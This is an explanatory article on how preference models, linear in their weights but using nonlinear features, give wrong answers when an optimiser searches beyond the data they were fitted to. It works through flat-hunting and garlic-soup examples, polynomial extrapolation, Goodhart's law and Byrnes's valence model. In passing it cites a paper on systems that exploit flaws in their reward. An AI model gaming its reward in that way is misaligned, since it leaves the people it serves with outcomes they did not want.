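# How preference models with nonlinear features fail when they are optimised beyond their data

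## Preferences as a weighted sum of features

A preference model is a formula that scores an option based on a description of it, with higher scores for options a person would prefer. Economists fit such models to purchases and travel choices, and AI developers fit them to people's judgements of chatbot answers. One of the simplest kinds multiplies each of a few measured properties, or features, by a weight for how much it matters, then adds up the results. It is easy to fit, and with some extra terms it can represent nonlinear preferences as well as linear ones. But it can match every choice in its data and still go badly wrong when used to search for the best option available.

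Take a person looking for a flat. Each flat on the market is an option, x. A feature is a number computed from an option, on which the option's value supposedly depends: here f₁(x) is the floor area in square metres and f₂(x) is the commute in minutes. A weight is the amount that one unit of a feature adds to the score, and it is negative for things the person dislikes. With k features the model is

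u(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x)

If the weight on area is 0.05 per square metre and the weight on commuting is −0.08 per minute, a 60 m² flat twenty minutes from work scores 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4, and an 80 m² flat forty-five minutes away scores 4.0 − 3.6 = 0.4. The weights also set an exchange rate between the two features. One more minute of commuting offsets 1.6 m² of floor area (0.08 divided by 0.05), so the larger flat, which is 25 minutes farther out, would need 40 extra square metres to match the smaller flat's score, but it has only 20.

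Preference models use features because there are too many options to score one at a time. *Reinforcement Learning with Features*, a textbook section on learning machines, makes the same point about the situations a machine can encounter, and adds that the designer has to find features adequate to the task, which is often difficult. With features, a model can score a flat nobody has ever rated as soon as someone measures it. But anything the features leave out has no effect on the score, so two flats with the same area and commute get the same score even if one of them has no windows.

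### Fitting the weights

If the flat-hunter has rated thirty flats out of ten, the usual method is least squares. It picks the weights that minimise the sum of squared gaps between ratings and scores:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w₀ − w₁f₁(xᵢ) − w₂f₂(xᵢ))²

Here yᵢ is the rating of flat i, and w₀ is a constant that sets the general level. Each gap is linear in the weights, so the sum of squares forms a bowl when plotted against them. At the bottom of the bowl the slope is zero in every direction. This gives one linear equation per weight, and a computer can solve these equations in a finite number of steps without a starting guess. There is exactly one answer if there are at least as many ratings as weights and no feature is a combination of the others.

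Often there are no ratings, only a record of which of two options somebody took. The standard tool here is the Bradley-Terry rule, under which the probability of preferring a to b is the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(b))))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The two flats above differ by 1.0, so the model has the flat-hunter taking the smaller, nearer one about 73 times in 100. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of how developers train language models on human judgements, note that when u is a weighted sum of features the whole problem becomes a logistic regression on feature differences. For this pair the differences are −20 m² and −25 minutes. The fit then looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as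 possible. No formula delivers them directly, but the likelihood has no false peaks and standard software can climb it. (There is one awkward case. If some set of weights gets every recorded choice right, doubling those weights makes the record more probable still, and the fit runs off to infinity unless the analyst penalises large weights.)

Choices determine u only up to an added constant. Adding 100 to every flat's score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, and so the predicted choices too. *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for the choice-modelling routine in the statistics package SAS, gives this as the reason a choice model has no overall intercept. A score of 1.4 therefore has meaning only relative to another flat's score, and doesn't show that a flat is good or even acceptable.

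Liu and colleagues conclude more generally that comparisons can identify only the directions in the weights that change score differences. If the flat-hunter has only ever compared flats with one bathroom, any weight on bathrooms fits the choices equally well. More commonly in practice, a feature varies slightly in the data, so the data hardly constrain its weight. This does little harm while the feature stays near its usual value, but a lot when somebody scores an option where the feature is large.

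### What "linear" means

The model above is called linear because it is linear in its weights. The features can be any function of the option, such as the square of the area, its logarithm, or the product of area and commute. The engineering course notes *Open Educational Resources* write the general form as a sum of terms aⱼfⱼ(x), which is linear in the unknown coefficients but not in x, and include polynomials as a special case.

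So a flat-hunter for whom extra space matters less and less needs no new machinery. Give the model two features for size, the area s and its square s², with weights 0.11 and −0.0005. Going from 40 to 60 m² now adds 1.2 to the score, and going from 60 to 80 adds only 0.8. To the fitting procedure, s² is one more column of numbers. This is absorbed nonlinearity: added features take care of the curvature, and the model stays linear in its weights. (Whether added features can absorb every curved preference is a separate question.)

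However, the formula also applies to flats larger than 80 m². Its score for size peaks at 110 m² and then falls. At 220 m² the size terms cancel exactly (24.2 − 24.2), so a very large flat gets the same score for size as one of 0 m². Whoever added the squared term presumably wanted only a gentle bend between 40 and 80 m².

### Observed range and feasible set

The observed range is the set of feature values that the data cover. For the flat-hunter, it might be areas from 40 to 80 m² and commutes from 10 to 45 minutes. A combination of values can fall outside the observed range even if each value is within it. For example, the data may include flats of 80 m² and flats with a ten-minute commute, but no flat with both. Using a fitted model outside its observed range is called extrapolation.

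The feasible set is everything the chooser could pick, and it need not match the observed range. Suppose the property website also lists a disused warehouse of 400 m², ninety minutes from work. The straight model, with 0.05 per square metre, scores it at 20 − 7.2 = 12.8, while the highest possible score in the observed range is 3.2. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the flat-hunter would choose the warehouse over the 60 m² flat with a probability of about 99.999%, even though the data contain no choices of anything like a warehouse.

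The curved model scores the same warehouse at −43.2, far below every ordinary flat. If the free constant is set so that the two models agree at 40 m², their scores differ by at most 0.2 between 40 and 80 m², but by 57.6 at 400 m². A difference of 0.2 changes the predicted probability of any choice by at most five percentage points, so it would take several hundred comparisons between 40 and 80 m², probably more, to tell the models apart.

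The same thing happens with real data, and a better fit doesn't prevent it. A fifth-degree polynomial in the year, fitted by least squares to the global temperature record from 1856 to the end of the 1990s, tracks the record visibly better than a straight line does, especially in the last twenty years. Extended to 2021, the polynomial gives a temperature 3.19 °C above the 1961–1990 average, and the straight line gives about 0.24 °C. The observed figure was 0.76 °C, according to the Met Office's *2021 continues warm global temperature series*, so the polynomial misses by nearly two and a half degrees and the line by half a degree. Climate scientists have revised the dataset since the 1990s, but by much less than the polynomial's error. StatsRef's *Polynomial regression*, a page in an online statistics handbook, warns that higher-order polynomials very commonly diverge fast beyond the sample,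 and recommends using the fitted curve only to interpolate within the range of the data.

### Predicting and optimising

Analysts normally set aside some of the ratings or choices, fit the model to the rest, and check how well it predicts the held-out data. This is a sound test of prediction, but it measures average accuracy over typical options, whereas an optimiser, such as a search algorithm or a person sorting a spreadsheet, picks the single option with the highest score.

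A model with a small average error can still lead the optimiser to a badly overrated flat. If a model is off by 0.1 on 999 flats and overrates one flat by 10, its average error is only about 0.11. But true values in the observed range run from −1.6 to 3.2 (taking the straight model as the truth there), so the overrated flat scores highest even if it is really the worst, and the optimiser picks it. The held-out test could easily miss that flat, and will certainly miss it if it lies outside the observed range, because held-out data come from the same range as the rest.

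Engineers meet this problem in offline optimisation, where they search for a new material or chip layout using only a fixed set of past tests. *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of the field by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), describes optimisers that exploit a model's inaccuracies in unseen regions and return misleadingly high estimates. This happens even if the model is as likely to underrate unfamiliar options as to overrate them, because a search for the maximum passes over the underrated options and selects an overrated one.

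*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) brings together impossibility results by Balkanski, Singer and others, which show that being accurate on average is not enough to make a model's top choice safe. One concerns maximum coverage, the problem of choosing, for example, a fixed number of clinic sites to reach as many villages as possible. With full information, a greedy rule that keeps adding the site that gains the most villages reaches at least 63% of the best possible total. A manageable number of examples is also enough to learn a formula that closely predicts the coverage of nearly all combinations of sites. But no method that has only those examples can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best total. The guaranteed fraction shrinks towards zero as the problem grows, however the examples are drawn. A similar result holds for convex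 functions, the bowl-shaped kind that are normally easiest to optimise. In that result, the function's values lie between 0 and 1, and no method can guarantee a value appreciably closer than 1/2 to the minimum.

The proofs all work in much the same way. The best option depends on a small piece of hidden structure that the examples almost never reveal, while the value of nearly every other option is easy to learn. These are worst-case results about families of functions built to be hard, and a model of somebody's taste in flats may well do better. But a good score on held-out examples can't rule out that the model will fail to find the best option.

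There are ways around the impossibility, but each has a drawback. One is to require accuracy everywhere to within a tiny margin, which Qian and colleagues consider too strong to hold in practice. Another, from Rosenfeld and colleagues, is to ask only for a choice that compares well with a sampled part of the options. Under that lower standard, being able to learn the function and being able to optimise it are equivalent. In the terms used here, this amounts to shrinking the feasible set towards the observed range. Qian and colleagues object that people usually want the best of all the options. They propose requiring accuracy only at the points an optimiser visits, and prove that this is enough for several standard algorithms. This requirement is much weaker than accuracy everywhere, but it applies to the points the algorithm visits while running on the learned model. A wrong model can lead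 the algorithm to different points, so nobody can list them in advance and collect data there.

*Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) questions the use of least squares, because a model that puts the candidates in the right order will find the best one even if its numbers are imprecise. Its ranking-based method outperformed twenty existing methods across a range of tasks. This is encouraging for models fitted to pairwise choices, which are already data about order. But the order has to be right among the options the optimiser reaches, and the flat-hunter's straight and curved models put the warehouse at opposite ends of the list.

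### Goodhart's law

The general name for this kind of trouble is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises it. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy in the United Kingdom, that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's paper on audit in British universities. People often tell the law as a story about cheating, with schools that teach to the test or managers who massage their figures. The flat-hunter's case needs no cheat. The score u is a proxy, an objective that stands in for what the person wants, and it was an honest and accurate one for ordinary flats. It fails because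 the search left the region where anyone had checked it. (Several distinct mechanisms share Goodhart's name, and this is only one of them.)

When the option with the highest score lies outside the observed range, its score depends entirely on the features someone chose and on weights fitted to other options. The straight model and the curved one fitted the flat-hunter's choices about equally well, but only one of them gives the warehouse the highest score.

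## Can every curved preference be made linear by adding features?

Any curved preference can be made linear in a trivial sense. Suppose the flat-hunter's true utility is a curved function u*(x). If u* is the only feature and has a weight of 1, the model is both linear in its features and exactly right. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) make this argument in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, about programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features and call this "not restrictive", because one of the features could be the reward itself.

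The argument is correct, but it doesn't help anyone who lacks u*. To compute u* for a flat, the analyst would need to know the flat-hunter's true utility for that flat, which is what the analyst is trying to find out.

Another version gives each flat its own feature, equal to 1 for that flat and 0 for all others. Each weight is then that flat's utility, so the model can represent any preference over a finite list. But ratings of thirty flats determine only those thirty weights, so the model can't score a flat that hasn't been rated.

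### What linearity costs once the features are fixed

Barreto and colleagues wanted linearity so that they could revalue a known plan when the reward changes, without carrying it out again. One of their illustrations is a producer whose production line is stable while prices vary. Suppose a production plan yields 10 chairs and 4 tables. It earns 400 when chairs sell for 20 and tables for 50. If the prices change to 30 and 40, the producer can calculate the new income, 460, without running the factory again. The "successor features" of the paper's title are the totals of each feature, discounted so that later amounts count for less. If the only feature were income at the old prices, the record would contain only the number 400, and the producer could not work out the new income from it.

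So the method is useful only if the same features serve for many different rewards. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), uses reward functions themselves as features for later tasks. This works because the designers already have the reward functions of the earlier tasks, but nobody has a person's preferences written out as a reward function.

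With a fixed set of features, linearity is a real restriction. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021), in *Successor Feature Representations*, give the example of a reward that peaks at a preferred value a of a feature φ:

R(φ) = exp(−(φ − a)²)

Someone's reward for room temperature might peak at 1 when the temperature is a and fall to 0.02 at a − 2 and a + 2. Over that range, the straight line with the smallest maximum error is flat at 0.51, because any slope that reduces the error on one side of the peak increases it on the other. This line gives every temperature the same score, and it is off by 0.49 at the peak and at both ends.

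Reinke and Alameda-Pineda point to a theorem that limits how much total reward a program can lose by relying on a linear approximation. The limit includes the largest error of the best linear approximation, multiplied by 2/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 20, so this term alone allows a loss of 9.8. Total reward in this example lies between about 0.2 and 10, so even the worst possible behaviour loses no more than 9.8, and the theorem does not rule it out.

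Their remedy does not assume that rewards are linear in the features. The program learns how often each feature value will occur, instead of only a discounted total for each feature, and can then evaluate any reward function of the features. In their experiments, this beat the linear method even on tasks with linear rewards. Someone still has to supply the reward function. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), a paper on systems that exploit flaws in their reward, still relies on the linear assumption.

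### Weierstrass's theorem

The temperature example also shows why people add features. With (φ − a)² as an extra feature, the largest error between a − 2 and a + 2 drops from 0.49 to 0.20, and with the fourth power as well it drops to 0.06. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that this kind of improvement has no floor. Take any continuous function f on a closed, bounded interval and any tolerance ε > 0, however small. Then there is a polynomial P with

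|f(x) − P(x)| < ε for every x in the interval.

Marshall Stone's later generalisation of the theorem covers functions of several inputs. Since polynomials are linear models, the theorem also supports linearity. This argument is much more useful than the trivial version because the analyst only needs to know that u* is continuous.

Preferences are not always continuous. If the flat-hunter's employer pays a housing allowance only for commutes under thirty minutes, the value of a flat jumps at thirty minutes, and every polynomial is off by at least about half the height of the jump somewhere near it. An on/off feature for the allowance solves this if the analyst knows where the jump is.

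The restriction to a bounded interval matters more, because a polynomial that fits well inside the interval can be badly wrong outside it. Two flat-hunters can agree about every flat between 40 and 80 m² and still disagree about the 400 m² warehouse. A polynomial that matches both of them in that range must then be wrong about at least one of them on the warehouse. In the temperature example, the fourth-power approximation gives a reward of about 17 at a + 4, where the true reward is practically zero.

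An analyst could choose a wider interval, say from 20 to 500 m², to include the warehouse. The theorem guarantees that a good polynomial exists there too. But finding its weights requires information about the flat-hunter's utility across the whole interval, and the thirty ratings cover only 40 to 80 m².

It also leaves open which powers to use. Herman Müntz and Otto Szász showed in the 1910s that, on an interval of positive numbers, a selection of powers is enough whenever the reciprocals of the exponents add up to infinity. The 10th, 20th, 30th and so on are enough, since 1/10 + 1/20 + 1/30 + … grows without limit. One analyst could therefore use every power of floor area and another only every tenth. Both could match the flat-hunter's utility between 40 and 80 m² to any tolerance and still predict very different utilities for the warehouse.

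### The price in features

Polynomial features also multiply quickly. With two inputs x and y, the terms up to degree 2 are 1, x, y, x², xy and y², six in all. In general, a term of degree at most d is a product of d factors, each of which is either one of the k inputs or the number 1. Repeats are allowed and order doesn't matter, so the number of terms is

C(k + d, d) = (k + d)! / (k! d!)

| Inputs (k) | Up to degree 2 | Up to degree 3 | Up to degree 5 |
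|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 21 |
| 10 | 66 | 286 | 3,003 |
| 20 | 231 | 1,771 | 53,130 |
| 100 | 5,151 | 176,851 | 96,560,646 |

Twenty inputs is a modest description of a flat, but a degree-3 polynomial in those inputs has 1,771 terms: a constant, the 20 inputs, 210 squares and pairwise products, and 1,540 cubic terms. With one weight per term, the flat-hunter would have to rate at least 1,771 flats to determine the weights. With fewer ratings, infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well but predict different ratings for other flats. An analyst can get a single answer by penalising large weights, but the choice among those sets then depends on the penalty, not the data. Anyone who uses polynomial features to infer rewards from demonstrations has the same number of weights to fit.

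### Composite concepts as features

The list can be much shorter if it contains only the combinations that matter. Steven Byrnes (2023), an AI alignment researcher, suggests something similar about the brain in *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*. He uses "valence" to mean a single number for how attractive the brain finds a thought. A plan with positive valence stays in mind and the person probably acts on it, while a plan with negative valence is replaced by another thought.

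As a simple model, Byrnes proposes that a thought's valence is roughly linear over the concepts in it. If someone imagines a teddy bear on their bed, the valence of that thought is a kind of weighted average of the valences of that particular bear, teddy bears in general, things on the bed and fuzzy things, depending on what the person is paying attention to. In a preference model, each feature would be how strongly the thought involves a concept, and its weight would be the concept's valence.

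People apply these weights to new situations. Byrnes regards a concept's valence as a learned rule of thumb. The more a plan involves a concept someone likes, the more likely they are to want to carry it out. He thinks people need such rules because the brain has to judge plans it has never encountered, but he distrusts them for broad concepts. "Religion" covers everything from ancient Shinto rituals to a Pope-themed trinket from a Vatican gift shop, so someone who gives it a single strong weight will misjudge some of what it covers. People may then redefine religion to exclude the exceptions.

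He also has a friend who dislikes the concept "capitalism", which he likes. They still tend to agree on specific economic policies, because they also disagree about what counts as capitalism and the two differences mostly cancel out. Two people can reach nearly the same judgements with different features (what counts as capitalism) and opposite weights (whether they like it), so the judgements alone don't determine the features or the weights.

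Byrnes himself raises several obvious counterexamples to linearity. For example, most drivers dislike traffic but like the thought "I'm going to avoid traffic". Suppose "traffic" has a valence of −4, "avoiding" has a valence of 0, and, for simplicity, a thought's valence is the sum of its concepts' valences. The thought then scores −4, which is wrong. Raising "avoiding" to +7 brings the total to a plausible +3, but then avoiding a good friend, whose valence is +5, scores an implausible +12. Avoidance reverses the value of whatever the person avoids, and a sum over the concepts can't reproduce that.

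Byrnes solves this by treating a composite concept as a separate feature. In his example of thinking about fighting an enemy, the enemy as an object of righteous indignation can have positive valence even if the plain concept of the enemy has negative valence. For the driver, "avoiding traffic" would get its own weight of +7, alongside −4 for "traffic" and 0 for "avoiding". The total would be +3, and scores involving friends would not change. This is absorbed nonlinearity again, because the composite is the product of two simpler features, like the xy term in a polynomial. A person with 1,000 concepts has 499,500 possible pairs, but the brain presumably forms only a small fraction of them.

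Byrnes had answered a counterexample by constructing a new family of concepts that suited the linear model better, which one commenter on the post called post hoc and potentially ad hoc. The commenter also saw little reason to expect that such a family would always exist, and asked how a privileged set of concepts arises for a given person. Byrnes replied that he hadn't tried to justify the claim and that readers had every right to be sceptical. He added that little else in the series depended on it, and that he would bet some weaker version holds, such as approximate linearity under certain circumstances. He declined to discuss how the cortex forms concepts, because he would prefer that researchers work this out later rather than sooner.

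The weaker part of the objection is that there may be no set of concepts that makes the judgements linear. By the absorption argument, such a set always exists, though it may be useless. The demand for a privileged set is harder to meet, because assuming linearity yields predictions only if the concepts are fixed before anyone sees the judgements.

Another commenter suggested that the brain may learn a rule that opposing something has the opposite valence to the thing itself. This rule and the composite account would fit past judgements about traffic equally well, but they can differ on new ones. Under the reversal rule, a driver who has just learned to dislike a new road toll should immediately like avoiding it. Under the composite account, "avoiding the toll" is a new feature, so the brain would still need a weight for it, which might come from similar concepts.

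### The 2026 revision

In June 2026 Byrnes rewrote his discussion of the counterexamples. He still thinks the linearity claim is basically right, but he now limits it to what he calls the "valence guess", a learned estimate of the valence a thought is about to receive. The actual valence often equals the guess, and is then linear too. But innate drives, such as those for eating when hungry or avoiding pain, can override the guess. In those cases the actual valence may not be linear, and predicting it requires studying the particular drive. He thinks overrides explain how someone can enjoy the thought of an enemy's defeat.

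Byrnes has a simpler suggestion for traffic. A driver who thinks about avoiding traffic is probably picturing clear roads, and clear roads are good, so there is nothing to explain. Or the driver may switch between picturing the jam and feeling relief that it doesn't apply, in which case innate drives are probably involved as well. Byrnes says he isn't sure of the details.

This is an improvement, because it attributes some of the curvature to innate circuits that neuroscientists could in principle study separately. But it also makes the linear claim harder to test from judgements alone. When a judgement doesn't fit, the explanation could be a composite concept, an override, or a different mental picture, and choosing between them requires independent evidence about what is happening in the person's head.

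When someone adds a composite feature to explain past judgements, the only evidence for its weight comes from the situations in which the feature occurred. Byrnes doesn't draw this conclusion, but it can be inferred from how models learn weights. Suppose "avoiding traffic" is an on/off feature that occurs in just one recorded judgement. Least squares will choose its weight to match that judgement exactly, and all the other weights will be the same as if the analyst had deleted the record. The match therefore doesn't test the feature. With forty cases, the weight is an average and much more reliable, though only for situations like those forty.

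Byrnes's account of learning has a similar limit, since the valence guess comes from past actual valences. Suppose the forty cases were all ordinary commutes on which the driver took a short detour around one jam. The weights of −4 and +7 fit them well, with a net +3 for each jam avoided. If the features now count jams, a trip across a gridlocked city that avoids fifty of them scores +150, and a drive on an empty road scores 0.

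## One fitted curve worked through

Suppose someone likes garlic in soup, up to a point. Their true utility for a pot with x cloves is

u(x) = 10x / (4 + x²)

The formula's value rises from 0 with no garlic to a peak of 2.5 at two cloves, then declines slowly towards zero without reaching it, so this person would rather have far too much garlic than none. An analyst who doesn't know the formula has exact readings of 0, 2, 2.5 and 2 for pots with 0, 1, 2 and 4 cloves.

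The analyst uses x, x² and x³ as features, plus a constant. Four readings determine the four numbers, and the constant comes out as 0:

p(x) = 3x − 1.125x² + 0.125x³

The model is linear in its weights, and it matches all four readings. Between 0 and 4 cloves its largest error is 0.077, at about 3.4 cloves. Its slope is 0.375(x − 2)(x − 4), so it correctly peaks at two cloves. For any two pots in the observed range, the predicted probability of a choice is off by less than four percentage points, so an analyst using choice data would need roughly two thousand comparisons of a well-chosen pair to notice the error.

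### Raising the limit

Now let a program choose the number of cloves with the highest score, up to some limit. A rearrangement of the cubic shows what it will do:

p(x) − 2.5 = (x − 2)²(x − 5) / 8

The squared factor is never negative, so every pot with fewer than five cloves scores below 2.5, except the pot with two, which scores exactly 2.5. Every pot with more than five scores above 2.5, and the score keeps rising with each added clove.

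| Limit | Program's choice | Predicted utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2 (tied with 5) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 10 | 42.5 | 0.96 |

The change at five cloves is abrupt. With a limit of 5.1, the program chooses 5.1 cloves, and true utility drops from 2.5 to 1.7 while the predicted score rises slightly to 2.6. Tests with every limit up to 5 would have shown the program making the right choice each time.

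The model scores the ten-clove pot 40 points above the two-clove pot. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that gap implies a chance of about 4 in a billion billion that the person prefers two cloves. The true utilities are 0.96 for ten cloves and 2.5 for two, so the person would actually choose ten cloves about 18% of the time.

The three terms of the cubic nearly cancel inside the observed range. At four cloves they are 12, −18 and 8, which add up to 2. At ten cloves they are 30, −112.5 and 125, and the cubic term has outgrown the others. The readings constrained the sum of the terms only for pots with up to four cloves.

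### Wrong shape and noisy readings

The readings so far were exact, so the error of 41.5 at ten cloves comes entirely from fitting a cubic to a curve that isn't one. Real readings also contain noise, which is a separate problem and needs a different fix.

Since the cubic passes through all four readings, each of its predictions is a weighted sum of them. At ten cloves the sum is

p(10) = −54y₀ + 160y₁ − 135y₂ + 30y₄

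where y₀ is the reading for no garlic, y₁ the reading for one clove, and so on. The weights add up to 1, but individually they are enormous. If the one-clove reading had been 2.1 instead of 2.0, the prediction would have been 16 points higher. If each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the prediction has a standard deviation of

0.1 × √(54² + 160² + 135² + 30²) ≈ 22

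At three cloves, the same calculation gives 0.18.

The sum of the squared weights is the leverage of a point. It converts the variance of one reading into the variance of the prediction there, and it equals about 3.4 at three cloves and 47,641 at ten. For any model fitted by least squares, the general formula is

h(x) = f(x)ᵀ(FᵀF)⁻¹f(x)

Here f(x) lists the feature values at x, including a 1 for the constant, and F is the table of those values with one row per reading. Statisticians usually calculate leverage for the data points, where it lies between 0 and 1. Leverage depends only on the features, so the analyst can calculate it before anyone tastes the soup.

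More data removes most of the noise. With 47,641 readings at each of the four points, the standard deviation at ten cloves falls to 0.1. But the prediction settles at 42.5, so the analyst becomes very confident in a number that is wrong by 41.5. Low leverage doesn't guarantee a good prediction either. A straight line fitted to the same four readings has a leverage of only 8 at ten cloves, but it predicts 5.0.

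The analyst could also place the readings better. *Optimal Polynomial Prediction Measures and Extremal Polynomial Growth* (2019) describes Hoel and Levine's result on how to divide readings among given points to make the prediction at one outside point as precise as possible. Each point's share of the readings should be proportional to the absolute value of its weight in the prediction. For a cubic and a target of ten cloves, the best points in the observed range are 0, 1, 3 and 4 cloves. With the right shares, they cut the noise in the prediction at ten cloves by 44% compared with equal shares at the original points. But even with exact readings at these four points, the cubic predicts 37.3, an error of 36.

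### How far apart two good fits can be

There is a general limit on how quickly polynomials can separate outside their data. Rescale the observed range so that it runs from −1 to 1. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree d, written T_d, stays between −1 and 1 in that range, and for x ≥ 1 it is

T_d(x) = ½[(x + √(x² − 1))^d + (x − √(x² − 1))^d]

*Convergence rate for weighted polynomial approximation on the real line* (2020) restates the classical inequality that no polynomial of degree d that stays between −1 and 1 in the range can be larger than T_d outside it. If two polynomials of degree d differ by at most e in the range, their difference is a polynomial of degree at most d, and dividing it by e brings it between −1 and 1 there. So outside the range the two can differ by as much as e × T_d(x), but no more.

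On the garlic scale, four cloves correspond to x = 1, five to 1.5, six to 2 and ten to 4. The possible disagreement grows by these factors:

| Degree | At 5 cloves | At 6 cloves | At 10 cloves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 7 | 31 |
| 3 | 9 | 26 | 244 |
| 5 | 61.5 | 362 | 15,124 |
| 10 | 7,564 | 262,087 | 457,470,751 |

Two cubics that agree to within 0.1 on every pot up to four cloves can therefore differ by 24 at ten cloves, and two tenth-degree polynomials by about 46 million. (Some statisticians exploit this growth on purpose. *Testing Support Size More Efficiently Than Learning Histograms* (2024) builds a statistical test around a polynomial that stays small on one interval and grows as fast as possible just outside it.)

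The bound applies only to the difference between two polynomials, so it doesn't limit the error when the true function isn't a polynomial. An analyst who wrongly assumed that u was a cubic, and knew that p was within 0.08 of u in the observed range, would conclude that the true value at ten cloves was within 20 of 42.5.

Adding more powers of x doesn't solve this, even with exact readings. Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, show that how far a polynomial fit can extrapolate depends on how far the true function extends smoothly into the complex numbers. The garlic curve is smooth for all real x, but its denominator is zero at x = 2i and x = −2i. For readings between 0 and 4, these zeros put the limit at 3 + √5, or about 5.24 cloves. Polynomials with more and more powers of x can approach the true curve up to that point, but there is no reason to expect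 them to do so beyond it.

Noise makes accurate prediction difficult even before 5.24 cloves. Demanet and Townsend find that the best achievable error scales as a fractional power of the noise, and that this power falls to zero at 5.24. It is about 0.35 at 4.5 cloves and 0.09 at five. Halving the error therefore requires readings about seven times as precise at 4.5 cloves and about 1,700 times as precise at five. No other method that assumes only this much smoothness does appreciably better.

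An analyst who knew that utility had the form ax/(b + x²) could find a = 10 and b = 4 from the readings at one and two cloves, and could then predict the utility of every pot exactly.

### False peaks

With the cubic, the optimiser goes to the limit because the weight on x³ is positive. Far enough out, the highest power outweighs all the others, so the sign of its weight determines whether the score eventually rises or falls. If the weight were negative, the score would peak and then fall, and the optimiser would stop at the peak.

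Such a peak can be harmless. A quadratic fitted to the same four readings by least squares has a weight of −0.41 on x². It fits much worse than the cubic, with errors of up to 0.42 in the observed range. It predicts −19.7 at ten cloves, but it peaks at 2.58 cloves, where true utility is 2.42. For any limit above five cloves, the program would do far better with this model than with the more accurate cubic.

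The peak can also be an artefact. Take someone who always wants more holiday but values each extra week less than the last, with a true utility of log₂(1 + x) for x weeks. The readings at 0, 1 and 3 weeks are 0, 1 and 2. The quadratic through them is

q(x) = (7x − x²) / 6

This curve is off by less than 0.09 between 0 and 3 weeks, about as little as the garlic cubic was in its own range. But it peaks at 3.5 weeks, while the true utility keeps rising. If up to ten weeks are available, the program chooses 3.5, which has a true utility of 2.17. Ten weeks would give 3.46.

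A false peak is also harder to notice than a run to the limit. Anyone who looked at a predicted utility of 42.5 for garlic soup, seventeen times the highest reading, would suspect the model. Suppose the analyst then adds a fifth exact reading, 2.31 at three cloves, and a feature for x⁴. The new model fits the observed range about as well as the cubic, with a largest error of 0.08, but its leading weight is −0.0096. It has a second peak at 8.2 cloves, with a predicted utility of 3.09. That is only 24% above the highest reading and looks quite plausible, but the true utility there is 1.15. (At ten cloves this model happens to be exactly right. At twenty it predicts −442.)

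Noise can also change the sign of the cubic's leading weight. The weight is almost always positive when the errors in the four original readings have a standard deviation of 0.1, but it is negative about 17% of the time when the standard deviation is 0.3.

The economists Aghion, Bloom, Blundell, Griffith and Howitt argued in a 2005 paper that innovation rises and then falls as competition increases, but that peak may not exist. *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners*, a 2025 post on a statistics blog, points out that without the fitted curve, the plotted data look like a relationship that flattens out. If that reading is right, a regulator who aimed for the fitted peak would hold competition back for no benefit.

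Data Colada, a blog on research methods, ran simulations to see how often a quadratic regression finds a U-shape that isn't there, and calls the false-positive rate "comically high". In some set-ups, the regression finds a U-shape every time in data generated from a logarithmic curve. The blog recommends fitting two straight lines instead, one to the low values of x and one to the high values, and accepting a U-shape only if their slopes have opposite signs. A more recent post applies the same criticism to a study that fitted a quadratic to people's use of AI and their creativity. The uncertainty around that curve is so large that more AI use might be associated with more creativity at every level of use. The two-line test is a better check for a turning point within the data, but it can't show whether there is one beyond the data's range.

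### Features with tamer tails

*Polynomial Regression as an Alternative to Neural Nets* (Cheng, Matloff and colleagues, 2019) reports that many authors advise against polynomials of degree higher than 2 or 3, partly because the fitted values become large at the edges of the data. The garlic cubic follows this advice. Cheng and colleagues themselves favour polynomials, which predicted held-out data at least as well as neural networks on every dataset they tried. They also argue that the data are bounded in almost every application, as human ages are, for example. This is a fair argument for prediction, but a program can put 200 cloves in a soup even if nobody has ever done so.

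Another approach is to use features that grow more slowly, or not at all. One candidate is s = x/(2 + x), which rises from 0 towards 1 as x increases. The cubic in s through the four garlic readings is 5s + 9s² − 18s³. Its largest error in the observed range is 0.044, so it fits better there than the cubic in x. Another is a natural spline, which joins cubic pieces smoothly at the readings and continues as a straight line beyond the last one. The analyst could instead keep the original cubic up to four cloves and hold the score constant at 2 beyond that.

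| Model | Prediction at 10 | Prediction at 100 | Choice if the limit is 100 | True utility of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic in x | 42.5 | 114,050 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Quadratic in x | −19.7 | −3,880 | 2.58 | 2.42 |
| Straight line | 5.0 | 42.3 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Cubic in x/(2 + x) | 0.0 | −3.4 | 2.11 | 2.50 |
| Cubic in x/(10 + x) | 0.92 | 22.7 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Natural spline | −0.28 | −34.5 | 2.03 | 2.50 |
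| Cubic, constant beyond 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.50 |
| Truth | 0.96 | 0.10 | 2 | 2.50 |

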